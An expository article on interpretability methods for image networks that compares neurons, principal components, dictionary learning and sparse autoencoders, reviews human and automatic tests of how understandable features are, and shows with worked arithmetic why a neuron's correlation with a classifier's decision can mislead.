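Components always do at least as well in this comparison, because they are by definition the perpendicular directions that explain the most variance. But the size of the gap shows that the neurons in fc1 largely rise and fall together, so studying them one at a time reveals much of the same information repeatedly.

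A direction can explain much of a layer's variance without affecting the network's decision, so Dey and colleagues also ran an ablation test. They removed more and more directions from a layer, starting with those of highest variance, and measured the network's accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing the top components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of top neurons. This is partly because each top component carries more variance than any single neuron, but the drop in accuracy also shows that the network uses these components.

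They then tested whether people could make sense of the directions. For each one, they showed 22 participants a row of pictures ordered from one end of the direction to the other, next to a shuffled version of the same row. Participants were asked which row changed coherently from left to right. If people can't tell, they presumably can't see what the direction stands for. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer, and the differences were largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

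I would expect — no single test of this kind settles the matter.

Seeing that a row of pictures has an order is easier than naming what changes or predicting how high a new photograph will score. The set-up may also favour components. A point far along one neuron's axis has that neuron very active and the others not, a pattern real images rarely produce if the neurons usually fire together. These results are for AlexNet and may not carry over to networks with a different design.

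### Variance is not meaning

A direction can have high variance without representing anything in particular, and an important pattern can have low variance if it is rare. A pattern that appears at strength 1 in half of all images has a variance of 0.25, while one that appears at the same strength in 1% of images has a variance of about 0.01. The components that explain 80% of the variance might leave out the rare pattern, even if it is what separates two kinds of scene.

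Principal components can't undo superposition either. If lamps, wheels and snow are equally rare and independent, the first component of the two-neuron layer is (0.71, 0.71), which explains two-thirds of the variance. Its value is 1 for snow and 0.71 for lamps and wheels, so it responds to all three patterns, while each neuron responded to only two. The second component is (0.71, −0.71), which is positive for lamps and negative for wheels.

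An earlier paper, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), showed the same weakness in an artificial layer of 28 filters that respond to stripes. The filters were built to differ only in the spacing of the stripes, their angle, and the order of light and dark, so the right answer was known. Principal component analysis recovered the spacing and the order but missed the angle, even with six components. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions and doesn't require them to be perpendicular, recovered all three properties.

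In the first layer of InceptionV1, 16 principal components recovered five of the seven properties that the researchers expected from earlier work, while 16 independent components recovered all seven. The researchers judged these matches by eye and acknowledge the risk of seeing what they hoped to see. But the failure on the artificial layer is hard to dismiss because that layer's properties were known in advance.

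### Learning a dictionary

Dictionary methods describe each set of activations as a sum of a few learned directions. One of these methods is non-negative matrix factorisation. Researchers put the activations in a table H, with one row per image patch and one column per neuron, and look for two tables U and W whose product is as close to H as possible:

minimise ‖H − UW‖², with no negative numbers in U or W

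Each row of W is a direction, and each row of U gives the amount of every direction in one patch. For patch i and k directions, this means

hᵢ ≈ uᵢ₁w₁ + uᵢ₂w₂ + … + uᵢₖwₖ

Because no value in the factorisation is negative, the directions can add up but not cancel. Unlike a principal component, a row of W can't represent "lamps minus wheels". This constraint suits activations after ReLU, which are also never negative. CRAFT, a 2023 method for explaining image classifiers, applies the factorisation to crops of images that the network assigns to one class. People can then try to name each direction by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

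The factorisation doesn't suit every kind of feature. On the artificial layer of stripe filters, it recovered none of the three properties. Dey and colleagues suggest that it may have failed because it doesn't allow negative numbers. That seems plausible, since a stripe's angle is not a part that can be added to an image.

Sparse autoencoders are a more direct response to superposition, because they usually learn many more directions than there are neurons. An autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to reproduce its own input. Here the input is the vector of activations h from the network they want to explain. The first step, the encoder, computes an amount z for each of m directions:

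z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

The second step, the decoder, adds up the directions d in those amounts:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b_dec

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over many inputs:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises large amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. m is now often 16 to 64 times the number of input dimensions.

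The two-neuron example shows what the second term does. Suppose the dictionary already contains the correct directions for lamps, wheels and snow, and the activations are (1, 1). The autoencoder can represent them as one unit of lamp plus one unit of wheel, or as 1.41 units of snow. Both reconstructions are exact, but the first has a penalty of 2λ and the second only 1.41λ, so training favours snow. This is the wrong answer for a photograph with a lamp and a wheel, but such photographs are rare. A sparse autoencoder therefore relies on features rarely appearing together, the same condition that makes superposition workable.

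### Testing whether the dictionary is right

Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to compare a dictionary with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore used synthetic data with known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each artificial activation vector by summing about 20 of them. They then trained four current sparse autoencoder designs on these vectors, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

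In the more realistic version of the test, some features were far more common than others, appearing in anywhere from about 3 in a million inputs to about 6 in 100. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest amounts for every input and sets the rest to zero, recovered 43%. The features the autoencoders found were almost entirely the most common ones. This fits the earlier arithmetic about variance, because missing a very rare feature hardly affects the average error.

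Frequency is only part of the explanation. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none while still explaining about 67% of the variance. In one of those three, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a learned direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With thousands of directions in 100 dimensions, a few can usually be combined into a fair approximation of almost any vector, whether or not they match the true features.

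Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions in which part of the dictionary stayed random. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at their random starting values, and in the second, the encoder's weights stayed fixed. In the third, called soft-frozen, the decoder's directions could move a little but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

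The evaluation used four standard measures, the first of which was explained variance. To measure interpretability, one language model wrote a description of each feature and another used it to predict which pieces of text would activate the feature. Sparse probing tested whether single features could identify concepts such as sentiment. Causal editing tested whether changing features could alter one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

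| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines come very close, but the table shows only the best baseline on each measure. The baseline with completely fixed decoder directions had an explained variance below 0.6 and scored between 0.55 and 0.6 on causal editing. Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

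The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point, so it can still learn a good deal. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowers that 0.6 to about 0.3, and causal editing still scored 0.68. The results show that a good score on these measures is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features. They don't show that trained dictionaries are meaningless, and Korznikov and colleagues don't claim that they do.

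### Dictionaries for image networks

All the scores in that table come from language models. For images, Korznikov and colleagues made only a small visual comparison between trained and random autoencoders on four layers of CLIP. In two of the layers, some trained features had clearer meanings than the random ones, but many in the other two remained ambiguous. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers have used sparse autoencoders less on vision models than on language models. Images also lack ready-made units like words, which makes it harder to check what a feature stands for.

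Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared several ways of choosing directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50. The layer had 256 neurons, and the network classified small photographs into ten categories. They scored each direction by automatically measuring how visually similar its five most activating images were. Directions from K-means, which groups images with similar activations and uses the centre of each group as a direction, scored highest, ahead of neurons, principal components, independent components, matrix factorisation and a sparse autoencoder.

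They also added the activations of every pair of neurons. Most pairs scored lower than the better of the two neurons alone, but a good fraction scored higher, including some pairs whose activations were uncorrelated. Pairing tended to help most for the neurons that were hardest to interpret. This is what one would expect if meaning is spread over several neurons.

Klindt and colleagues regard their results as consistent with superposition, and they are, but combinations of neurons could also be more readable than single neurons if the features were simply rotated relative to the neurons. K-means did equally well with 128, 256 and 512 directions. The largest number is twice the number of neurons, but groups of similar images needn't correspond to separate features of the network. The advantage over neurons also appeared in untrained networks, so learning can't account for all of it. The score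 uses only the top five images, so it provides little information about weaker activations. It is also only a stand-in for human judgement, which Colin and colleagues measured directly by testing how people interpreted neurons and dictionary elements.

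## How understandability is measured in people

Researchers measure how understandable a neuron is by giving people a task with right and wrong answers. A person studies an explanation of the neuron, usually the images that activate it most, and then predicts how it will respond to images they haven't seen. The more often people are right, the more understandable the neuron is. The same test works for any other feature. Asking people whether a neuron makes sense is a poor test, because they can feel that they understand it when they don't.

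People can sometimes guess correctly with no explanation at all, and a good measure has to allow for that. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as a difference:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If people's predictions are right 80% of the time with an explanation and 70% without one, the explanation's score is 10 percentage points. The definition is meant for predictions about a whole model, but the subtraction works just as well for one neuron. Many experiments have assumed that people without an explanation would be right 50% of the time, which turned out to be wrong.

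### Choosing between two photographs

The standard task comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). Each trial concerns one neuron. The participant sees nine images that activate it very strongly on one side and nine that activate it very weakly on the other. Between them are two new photographs, one from each extreme. The participant picks the one they think activates the neuron strongly by clicking a number from 1 to 3, which also records their confidence. They are then shown the right answer.

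Participants don't have to name the pattern or know what a neuron is. The researchers told lay participants that they were looking for a computer program's "favorite images". Occasionally, one of the two photographs was a copy of an image at the side, which made the answer obvious and let the researchers identify anyone who wasn't paying attention.

In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 neurons from InceptionV1. They were right 92% of the time when the images at the sides were photographs, and 82% when they were synthetic pictures from feature visualisation. With no images at the sides, they were right close to 50% of the time. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. The number of photographs mattered more than expertise. People scored 73% with a single strongly activating photograph,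 and 91% with nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating ones.

These scores are closer to an upper limit than to an average, as Borowski and colleagues intended. In the trials with nine images per side, the right answer came from the 110 most activating images out of 50,000, and the wrong one from the 20 least activating. It isn't clear how people did so well. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right photograph, and three participants stressed how much they had relied on the weakly activating images.

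### Covering part of a photograph

A person can match photographs without knowing which part of them the neuron responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested whether people could predict how covering part of a photograph would change a neuron's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activates the neuron and made two copies, each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels covered up. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more. If a neuron responds to dogs' eyes, someone who understands it should pick the copy where the eyes are visible, even if much of the dog is hidden.

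The main experiment had 323 crowd workers, each of whom saw one kind of explanation or none. Workers who saw no explanation were right 60% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw synthetic pictures. Photographs, blurred photographs and a mixture of photographs and synthetic pictures all gave about the same result as synthetic pictures alone. The explanation utility was therefore only about 7 points, compared with roughly 40 for photographs in the original task. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only 1–6 points better than the crowd workers.

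People beat 50% without an explanation because some parts of a photograph usually matter more than others. Always keeping the main object visible scored 63%, and so did always covering the patch with less variation.

The low score is partly due to the test. A fixed square can't neatly cover an eye, and in some trials the two squares had similar effects, which made the choice harder. Still, the results suggest that people can score 92% on the matching task without knowing what causes a neuron to fire.

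### Nine networks compared

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the matching task to compare nine networks. There was some reason to expect larger networks to be easier to understand, since having more neurons reduces the need for them to share patterns. The team collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 neurons, and 76,000 of those responses passed every quality check.

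With photographs as explanations, all nine networks scored around 80%. More parameters didn't help, and neither did training on 400 million images instead of about one million. GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, did slightly better than the newest designs. Synthetic pictures were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with both.

The most important result came when the researchers made the task harder. For two of the networks, they kept the same extreme images at the sides but chose middle photographs from around the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations instead of the very top. Scores fell sharply, almost to 50% with synthetic pictures. They fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the team tested only photographs. The neurons that people found easiest at the extremes didn't reliably stay easy when the middle photographs were less extreme.

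People who had studied a neuron's top images couldn't predict its ordinary behaviour well, whether or not the harder task was fair. The task would be unfair if a neuron responded to one thing at its highest activations and something else at lower ones. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distributions of activations and found none, but a smooth distribution can still contain a mixture of patterns.

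### Replacing the participants with software

Experiments with people are too expensive to run on a whole network. Testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Several groups have therefore tried to predict how well people would do in these experiments.

Klindt and colleagues compared their automatic similarity score with people's choices on the matching task. The two agreed moderately well in the early layers of a ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Agreement was worse in later layers, so the researchers restricted the rest of their analysis to an early layer.

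A better substitute is the Machine Interpretability Score of Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. A program takes the same test as a person. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how alike two images are, to compare each photograph in the middle with the images at the sides. Call the strongly activating images E⁺ and the weakly activating ones E⁻, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph q and a set E. The program computes

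Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

for the right photograph, q⁺, and the wrong one, q⁻. Its probability of choosing correctly is

P = σ(α × [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets how decisive the program is. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong images and 0.4 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.5. Then Δ is 0.2 for q⁺ and −0.2 for q⁻, so the program leans towards the right answer. A neuron's score is the average of P over 20 trials.

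The scores correlated at 0.98 with people's average results for whole networks and at 0.80 for individual neurons. Noise in the human data would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82 for neurons. To test the scores' predictions, Zimmermann and colleagues picked the neurons with the highest and lowest scores in two networks and showed them to 236 new participants, who found them easy or hard as predicted. They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks and found that networks that classified images better tended to have less interpretable neurons.

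This is strong evidence that the program predicts how people do on the matching task, but it can't show that the task measures understanding. If people can get the right answer by a shortcut, a program that imitates them will give high scores when the same shortcut works. The formula allows one such shortcut, because the program can rule out q⁻ simply for resembling the weakly activating images.

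Other automatic measures need the same kind of checking. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared automatic measures of explanation quality with experiments on people, and found that the measures didn't reflect what mattered to the people. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes one score for how clearly a feature's example images share a theme and another for whether they contain several themes, and tests its measures in user studies.

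### Neurons against dictionary elements

Nearly all of this work tested single neurons. If patterns are spread over several neurons, low scores might result from testing single neurons rather than from the network itself. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues directly compared neurons with dictionary elements. They recruited 481 people for three experiments on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, with 80 neurons from each.

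The researchers paired each neuron with a dictionary element. They took the 300 images that most activated the neuron and used CRAFT, the matrix factorisation method, to learn ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. As the dictionary element, they kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. One group of participants did the matching task for the neurons and another did it for the dictionary elements.

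The first experiment used the standard task and showed that people can solve it by sorting the images by subject instead of finding the pattern the neuron responds to. Colin and colleagues call this problem a semantic confound. In one trial, the weakly activating images showed monkeys, and so did one of the two photographs in the middle. Participants could choose the other photograph because it didn't show a monkey, without any idea of what the neuron responded to.

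For the other two experiments, they chose weakly activating images that showed the same kinds of things as the strongly activating ones. If the strongly activating images showed dogs and chairs, they looked for dogs and chairs among the 400 images that activated the neuron or element least. Where ImageNet's labels gave too few matches, they used broader categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each experiment.

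| Network and task | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard task | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet-50, matched subjects | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG-16, matched subjects | 77.1 | 81.5 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Dictionary elements did better in all three experiments, and matching the subjects widened their lead in the ResNet-50 from 4.7 points to 8.9, so the shortcut probably doesn't explain their advantage. Some of the shortcut may remain, though, because the researchers looked through the new trials by hand and judged that the matching had only partly worked.

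The design may also have slightly favored the dictionary elements, since the method learned them from some of the images that could later appear in the trials. And each element came from the top images of a single neuron, so the results may not apply to a dictionary learned from a layer's activations on all kinds of images.

The gap between dictionary elements and neurons seems to grow with depth. People did better on dictionary elements from deeper layers, with correlations between depth and performance of 0.35 in the ResNet-50 and 0.38 in the VGG-16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The contrast is clear in the ResNet-50 but much less so in the VGG-16.

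### Why the choice of directions changed the ranking

Judged by their neurons, the two networks were about equally understandable, at 76.2% for the ResNet-50 and 77.1% for the VGG-16. Judged by dictionary elements, the ResNet-50 was ahead by 85.1% to 81.5%. Colin and colleagues explain this by how far each network spreads its patterns over several neurons. They measured how close each dictionary element d is to a single neuron, in a layer of p neurons:

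axis-alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights in d, which are never negative, and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a layer of four neurons, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores about 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The average was 0.40 for the ResNet-50 and 0.45 for the VGG-16, so the ResNet-50's elements were somewhat more spread out across neurons. Testing its neurons one at a time would therefore miss more of what people could understand.

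The researchers take this as a sign of greater superposition in the ResNet-50. That may be right, but patterns that are merely rotated relative to the neurons would also lower the score. Either would explain the ranking, because in both cases single neurons are the wrong directions to test.

### Scoring well without an explanation

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, measured how well people can do on the matching task by elimination. The researchers replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the neuron's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which carry almost no information about what the neuron responds to. People scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, where guessing would give 50%. The weakly activating images were still on the screen, so participants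 could rule out the photograph that resembled them.

In the nine-model comparison, the ResNet-50 scored about 83% and ViT-B/32 about 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves roughly 23 points for the ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order. But the ResNet-50 had less room to improve on its baseline. It gained 23 of the 40 points available, and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of 46.4, which is about 57% for both. The baselines differ by 6.4 points, so a 3-point gap between two networks on this task means very little.

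The same problem affects the ranking of the ResNet-50 above the VGG-16, which is based on a difference of 3.6 points. Matching the subjects should have reduced the difference in baselines, but by an unknown amount. The 8.9-point advantage of dictionary elements over neurons in the ResNet-50 is more reliable.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues then designed two tests that gave participants no wrong photograph to rule out. They ran these tests on six vision transformers, which are not convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and repeatedly combines information between them. Two of the six, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are trained for general use. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone.

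The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on each model's last layer or, for the supervised models, the layer before it. To choose which features to test, the researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each model and found the three features that mattered most to the classification of each of 559 varied ImageNet photographs. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic picture of it, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where it was active in those photographs.

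In the localizability test, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on p, the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the place they clicked, and on p_μ, the share with a value below the average:

score = 0.5 × p / p_μ, if p is less than p_μ

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

Suppose 70% of the pixels are below average and someone clicks on a spot hotter than 85% of them. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.75. A click on a spot of exactly average heat scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance level. This only approximates chance, since random clicks on this heatmap would average 0.40. People also don't click at random. Someone who always clicked on the main object might score well without understanding the feature, much as keeping the main object visible worked in the occlusion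 test.

In the semanticity test, participants described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to score each description's plausibility by comparing it with the most active parts of the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19 on average, and the highest scores are around 0.35. The researchers also measured agreement between different people's descriptions of the same feature by how similar they were.

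The table shows median scores for the three measures and average confidence, based on about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Localizability is scored from 0 to 100.

| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
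| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on all three measures. CLIP was one of the models tested and was also used to score plausibility, but this doesn't explain the result, because ViT-B also beat the four foundation models under each of six other scoring models. The choice of features might have favoured the supervised models, though, because they learned to recognise named classes and the test used the features that mattered most for sorting ImageNet photographs into such classes.

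### Confidence, capability and only six models

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, with an average confidence of 3.68, but these features were among the hardest to interpret. Of the six models, DINOv2 came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. People often clicked in the wrong place, and their descriptions differed. This matters because researchers have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable representations. The gap between confidence and performance is also a good reason to test people's predictions instead of asking for their impressions.

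More capable models weren't easier to understand. Localizability had a correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, −0.54 with performance on segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions), and 0.12 with performance on perceptual grouping (which tests whether a model can identify which patches belong to the same object). None of these correlations was significant, nor were those for plausibility and agreement.

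Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and task performance are largely unrelated, but six models are too few to establish that. A correlation across six models must exceed roughly 0.8 in magnitude to be significant, so a fairly strong relationship could easily go undetected. For example, the correlation between plausibility and segmentation performance was −0.77. The nine-model comparison also found no benefit from accuracy when people studied photographs, and the automatic scores for 835 networks pointed to a negative relationship. Together, the results suggest that better models are, if anything, harder to understand.

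The same caution applies to the paper's positive findings. Models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions scored higher, with correlations of 0.91 for localizability, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. It makes sense that a feature confined to a headboard is easier to point to and describe than one spread over half a bedroom. But there are only six models, and they differ in many other ways, including their training.

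### Recognising a pattern and knowing its role

These tests all measure whether participants can tell when or where a feature is active, or what it looks like, but not whether they know what the network does with it. A participant could get every trial right for a lamp neuron and still not know whether it raises or lowers the "bedroom" score, because the tests don't show the weights.

The two studies by Colin's group checked that the features mattered to the networks by multiplying each feature's activation by how sensitive the class score is to a small change in that activation. By this measure, dictionary elements and their matching neurons were about equally important in the ResNet-50, and the dictionary elements were slightly more important in the VGG-16. The transformer study used the same measure to choose its features. This rules out the possibility that participants were learning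 to recognise patterns the networks ignored. But the researchers did this check themselves, and the participants' scores don't measure whether they could have predicted the networks' decisions.

Debugging utility, another measure from Barez and colleagues, comes closer to testing that. It is the probability that people fix a model's error with an explanation, minus the probability that they fix it without one. For example, if a scene classifier mislabelled hotel rooms as bedrooms, recognising the lamp neuron's pattern might not help anyone find the mistake.

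## What a neuron's correlation with a decision shows

Someone trying to find out why a scene classifier mistakes hotel rooms for bedrooms might start by listing the neurons whose activations rise and fall with the bedroom score across thousands of photographs. A neuron can make this list without helping to produce the score, because its correlation with the score depends on how it varies with every other neuron in the layer as well as on its own weight in the readout. Its own weight may have very little effect on the correlation.

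### Where the correlation comes from

In ResNet-18, the score is a weighted sum of the 512 activations in the embedding, f = w · h + b. (For a choice between two classes, f can be the difference between their scores and w the difference between their weights.) Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For neuron j and the score, it is

Cov(hⱼ, f) = w₁Cov(hⱼ, h₁) + w₂Cov(hⱼ, h₂) + … + w₅₁₂Cov(hⱼ, h₅₁₂)

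The constant b drops out because it never varies. If we put the covariances between all pairs of neurons in a table Σ, with 512 rows and 512 columns, the same equation for the whole layer is

Cov(h, f) = Σw

Dividing by the standard deviations of the neuron and the score turns this into a correlation:

Corr(hⱼ, f) = (Σw)ⱼ / (σⱼ × √(wᵀΣw))

Only one of the 512 terms in the sum comes from neuron j itself: its weight times its variance. The other 511 come from the neurons it varies with. If neuron j has a weight of zero, only its own term disappears. A neuron that responds to bedside lamps could therefore have no effect on the bedroom score and still correlate strongly with it, because lamps and beds tend to appear in the same photographs and the readout gives weight to neurons that respond to beds.

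Σ depends on the earlier layers and the photographs run through the network, not on the readout. The same lamp neuron might not correlate with the bedroom score at all across photographs from a lamp shop, even though the network hasn't changed.

### 512 neurons, 100 of them used

Suppose a layer of 512 neurons has to separate two equally common classes, written as +1 and −1. Each neuron's activation is the class plus random noise that has a variance of 4 and is independent across neurons. The readout adds up the activations of 100 neurons and ignores the other 412. The sign of a single neuron's activation gives the right class only 69% of the time, but the sign of the sum is almost never wrong, because most of the noise averages out.

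Each neuron has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. Any two neurons have a covariance of 1, because the class is all they share. The score has a variance of 100² × 1 + 100 × 4 = 10,400. This gives

used neuron: covariance 5 + 99 × 1 = 104, correlation 104 / √(5 × 10,400) = 0.46

unused neuron: covariance 100 × 1 = 100, correlation 100 / √(5 × 10,400) = 0.44

Only 5 of the used neuron's covariance of 104 comes from the neuron itself. The two correlations differ by about 0.02, which is about the typical error in a correlation measured on 1,000 photographs. Ranking the neurons by measured correlation would put many unused ones above used ones.

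If the readout adds up a different 100 neurons instead, the network reaches its decision in a completely different way, but no neuron's correlation changes by more than 0.02. In this example, the correlations describe the embedding, and we can learn almost nothing from them about how the classifier decides.

Real embeddings aren't this uniform, but they contain a lot of repetition. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the neurons in the embedding and trained a new linear classifier on them for another task. With a ResNet-18, they could keep only 20% of the 512 neurons, about 100, and still get 90% of the performance on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For tasks with around 100 classes, they had to keep half. So many different sets of neurons could support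 much the same decisions, although this doesn't mean that the network's own readout relies on only a few neurons.

### Comparing photographs of the same class

Most of the correlation in the example comes from the class, because both the score and every neuron go up for one class and down for the other. One remedy is to check whether the neuron still varies with the score within each class.

Within a class, only the noise varies. A used neuron adds its own noise to the score, so its covariance with the score is 4. Its standard deviation is now 2 and the score's is √400 = 20, which gives a correlation of 4 / (2 × 20) = 0.10. An unused neuron's noise never reaches the score, so its correlation is exactly 0. With 1,000 photographs of the class, chance would produce correlations of about 0.03, so the two kinds of neuron are fairly easy to tell apart.

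A neuron can contribute to the decision and still have a correlation of only 0.10, because the readout spreads its weight over 100 neurons. When k such neurons have equal weight, each one's within-class correlation is 1/√k. If the readout used all 512 neurons equally, each correlation would be 0.04.

The control works here because the noise is independent. Suppose instead that a quarter of each neuron's noise variance, 1 out of 4, comes from something that affects the whole layer, such as the room's lighting. This common noise doesn't cancel out when the readout adds up 100 neurons, so the score's variance within the class is 100² × 1 + 100 × 3 = 10,300. The unused neurons have the same common noise, so they correlate with the score again.

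| Correlation with the score | Used neuron | Unused neuron |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| One class, independent noise | 0.10 | 0 |
| One class, a quarter of the noise shared | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem, because they can record from neurons in a brain but can't read off the weights. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, derive the same formula for the correlation between a neuron and an animal's choice over repeated trials with an identical stimulus. They point out that a neuron the brain doesn't use can still correlate with the choice if it varies with one the brain does use. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* goes further and argues that a neuron's correlation with choices is better evidence of which neurons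 it is connected to than of whether it takes part in the decision.

In one set of experiments, monkeys judged which way they were heading. Neurons in brain area VIP predicted their choices substantially better than neurons in area MSTd, but inactivating MSTd made the monkeys worse at the task, and inactivating VIP didn't. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found that the data fitted two opposite accounts, that the brain gives VIP too much weight or that it gives VIP too little, depending on how the noise is correlated.

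*Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* discusses the possibility that the brain areas that make a decision send signals back to sensory neurons, so that the decision drives the neurons. A ResNet-18 is simpler because it has no such feedback. A correlation between one of its neurons and its decision must come either from the neuron's own influence on the decision or from the other neurons and the images that the neuron varies with.

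Image networks are harder in another way, though. Neuroscientists can repeat a stimulus many times and study how the responses vary. A trained image network normally gives the same answer to the same photograph every time, so researchers have to compare different photographs of the same class. Two photographs of bedrooms differ in their light, furniture and camera angle, and each of these affects many neurons at once, so neurons are likely to share "noise". The exact zero in the middle row of the table is therefore probably rare.

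### A neuron that is needed but doesn't correlate

Shared noise also affects how a good readout weighs neurons. If warm light raises the activity of many neurons that respond to beds, the network can identify rooms more accurately by subtracting the light's effect. It needs a neuron that measures the light to do this, even if the light is uncorrelated with the kind of room.

The smallest version of this has two neurons. One carries the signal s plus a disturbance d, and the other carries only the disturbance:

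x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

f = x₁ − x₂ = s

Let s be the class, ±1, and let d be independent of it with a variance of 4. Let the two neurons be x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. Alone, x₁ gives the right class 69% of the time, and x₂ is no better than guessing. Together they always determine the class, because the score x₁ − x₂ equals s. But x₂ has no correlation with the score, because d is independent of s. The general formula agrees. With the two neurons' covariances as the rows of Σ and weights of 1 and −1, the covariance with the score is 5 − 4 = 1 for x₁ and 4 − 4 = 0 for x₂.

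Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor. A search for neurons that correlate with the decision would miss it, and looking within one class doesn't help, because the score is constant there. But fixing x₂ at its average leaves the disturbance in the score, and accuracy falls back to 69%.

A linear classifier can give a suppressor more weight than the neuron that carries the signal. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels whose disturbances are only partly related. The first channel correlates with the class at 0.83 and the second at 0.04. The best possible linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and the classifier's output correlates with the class at 0.92.

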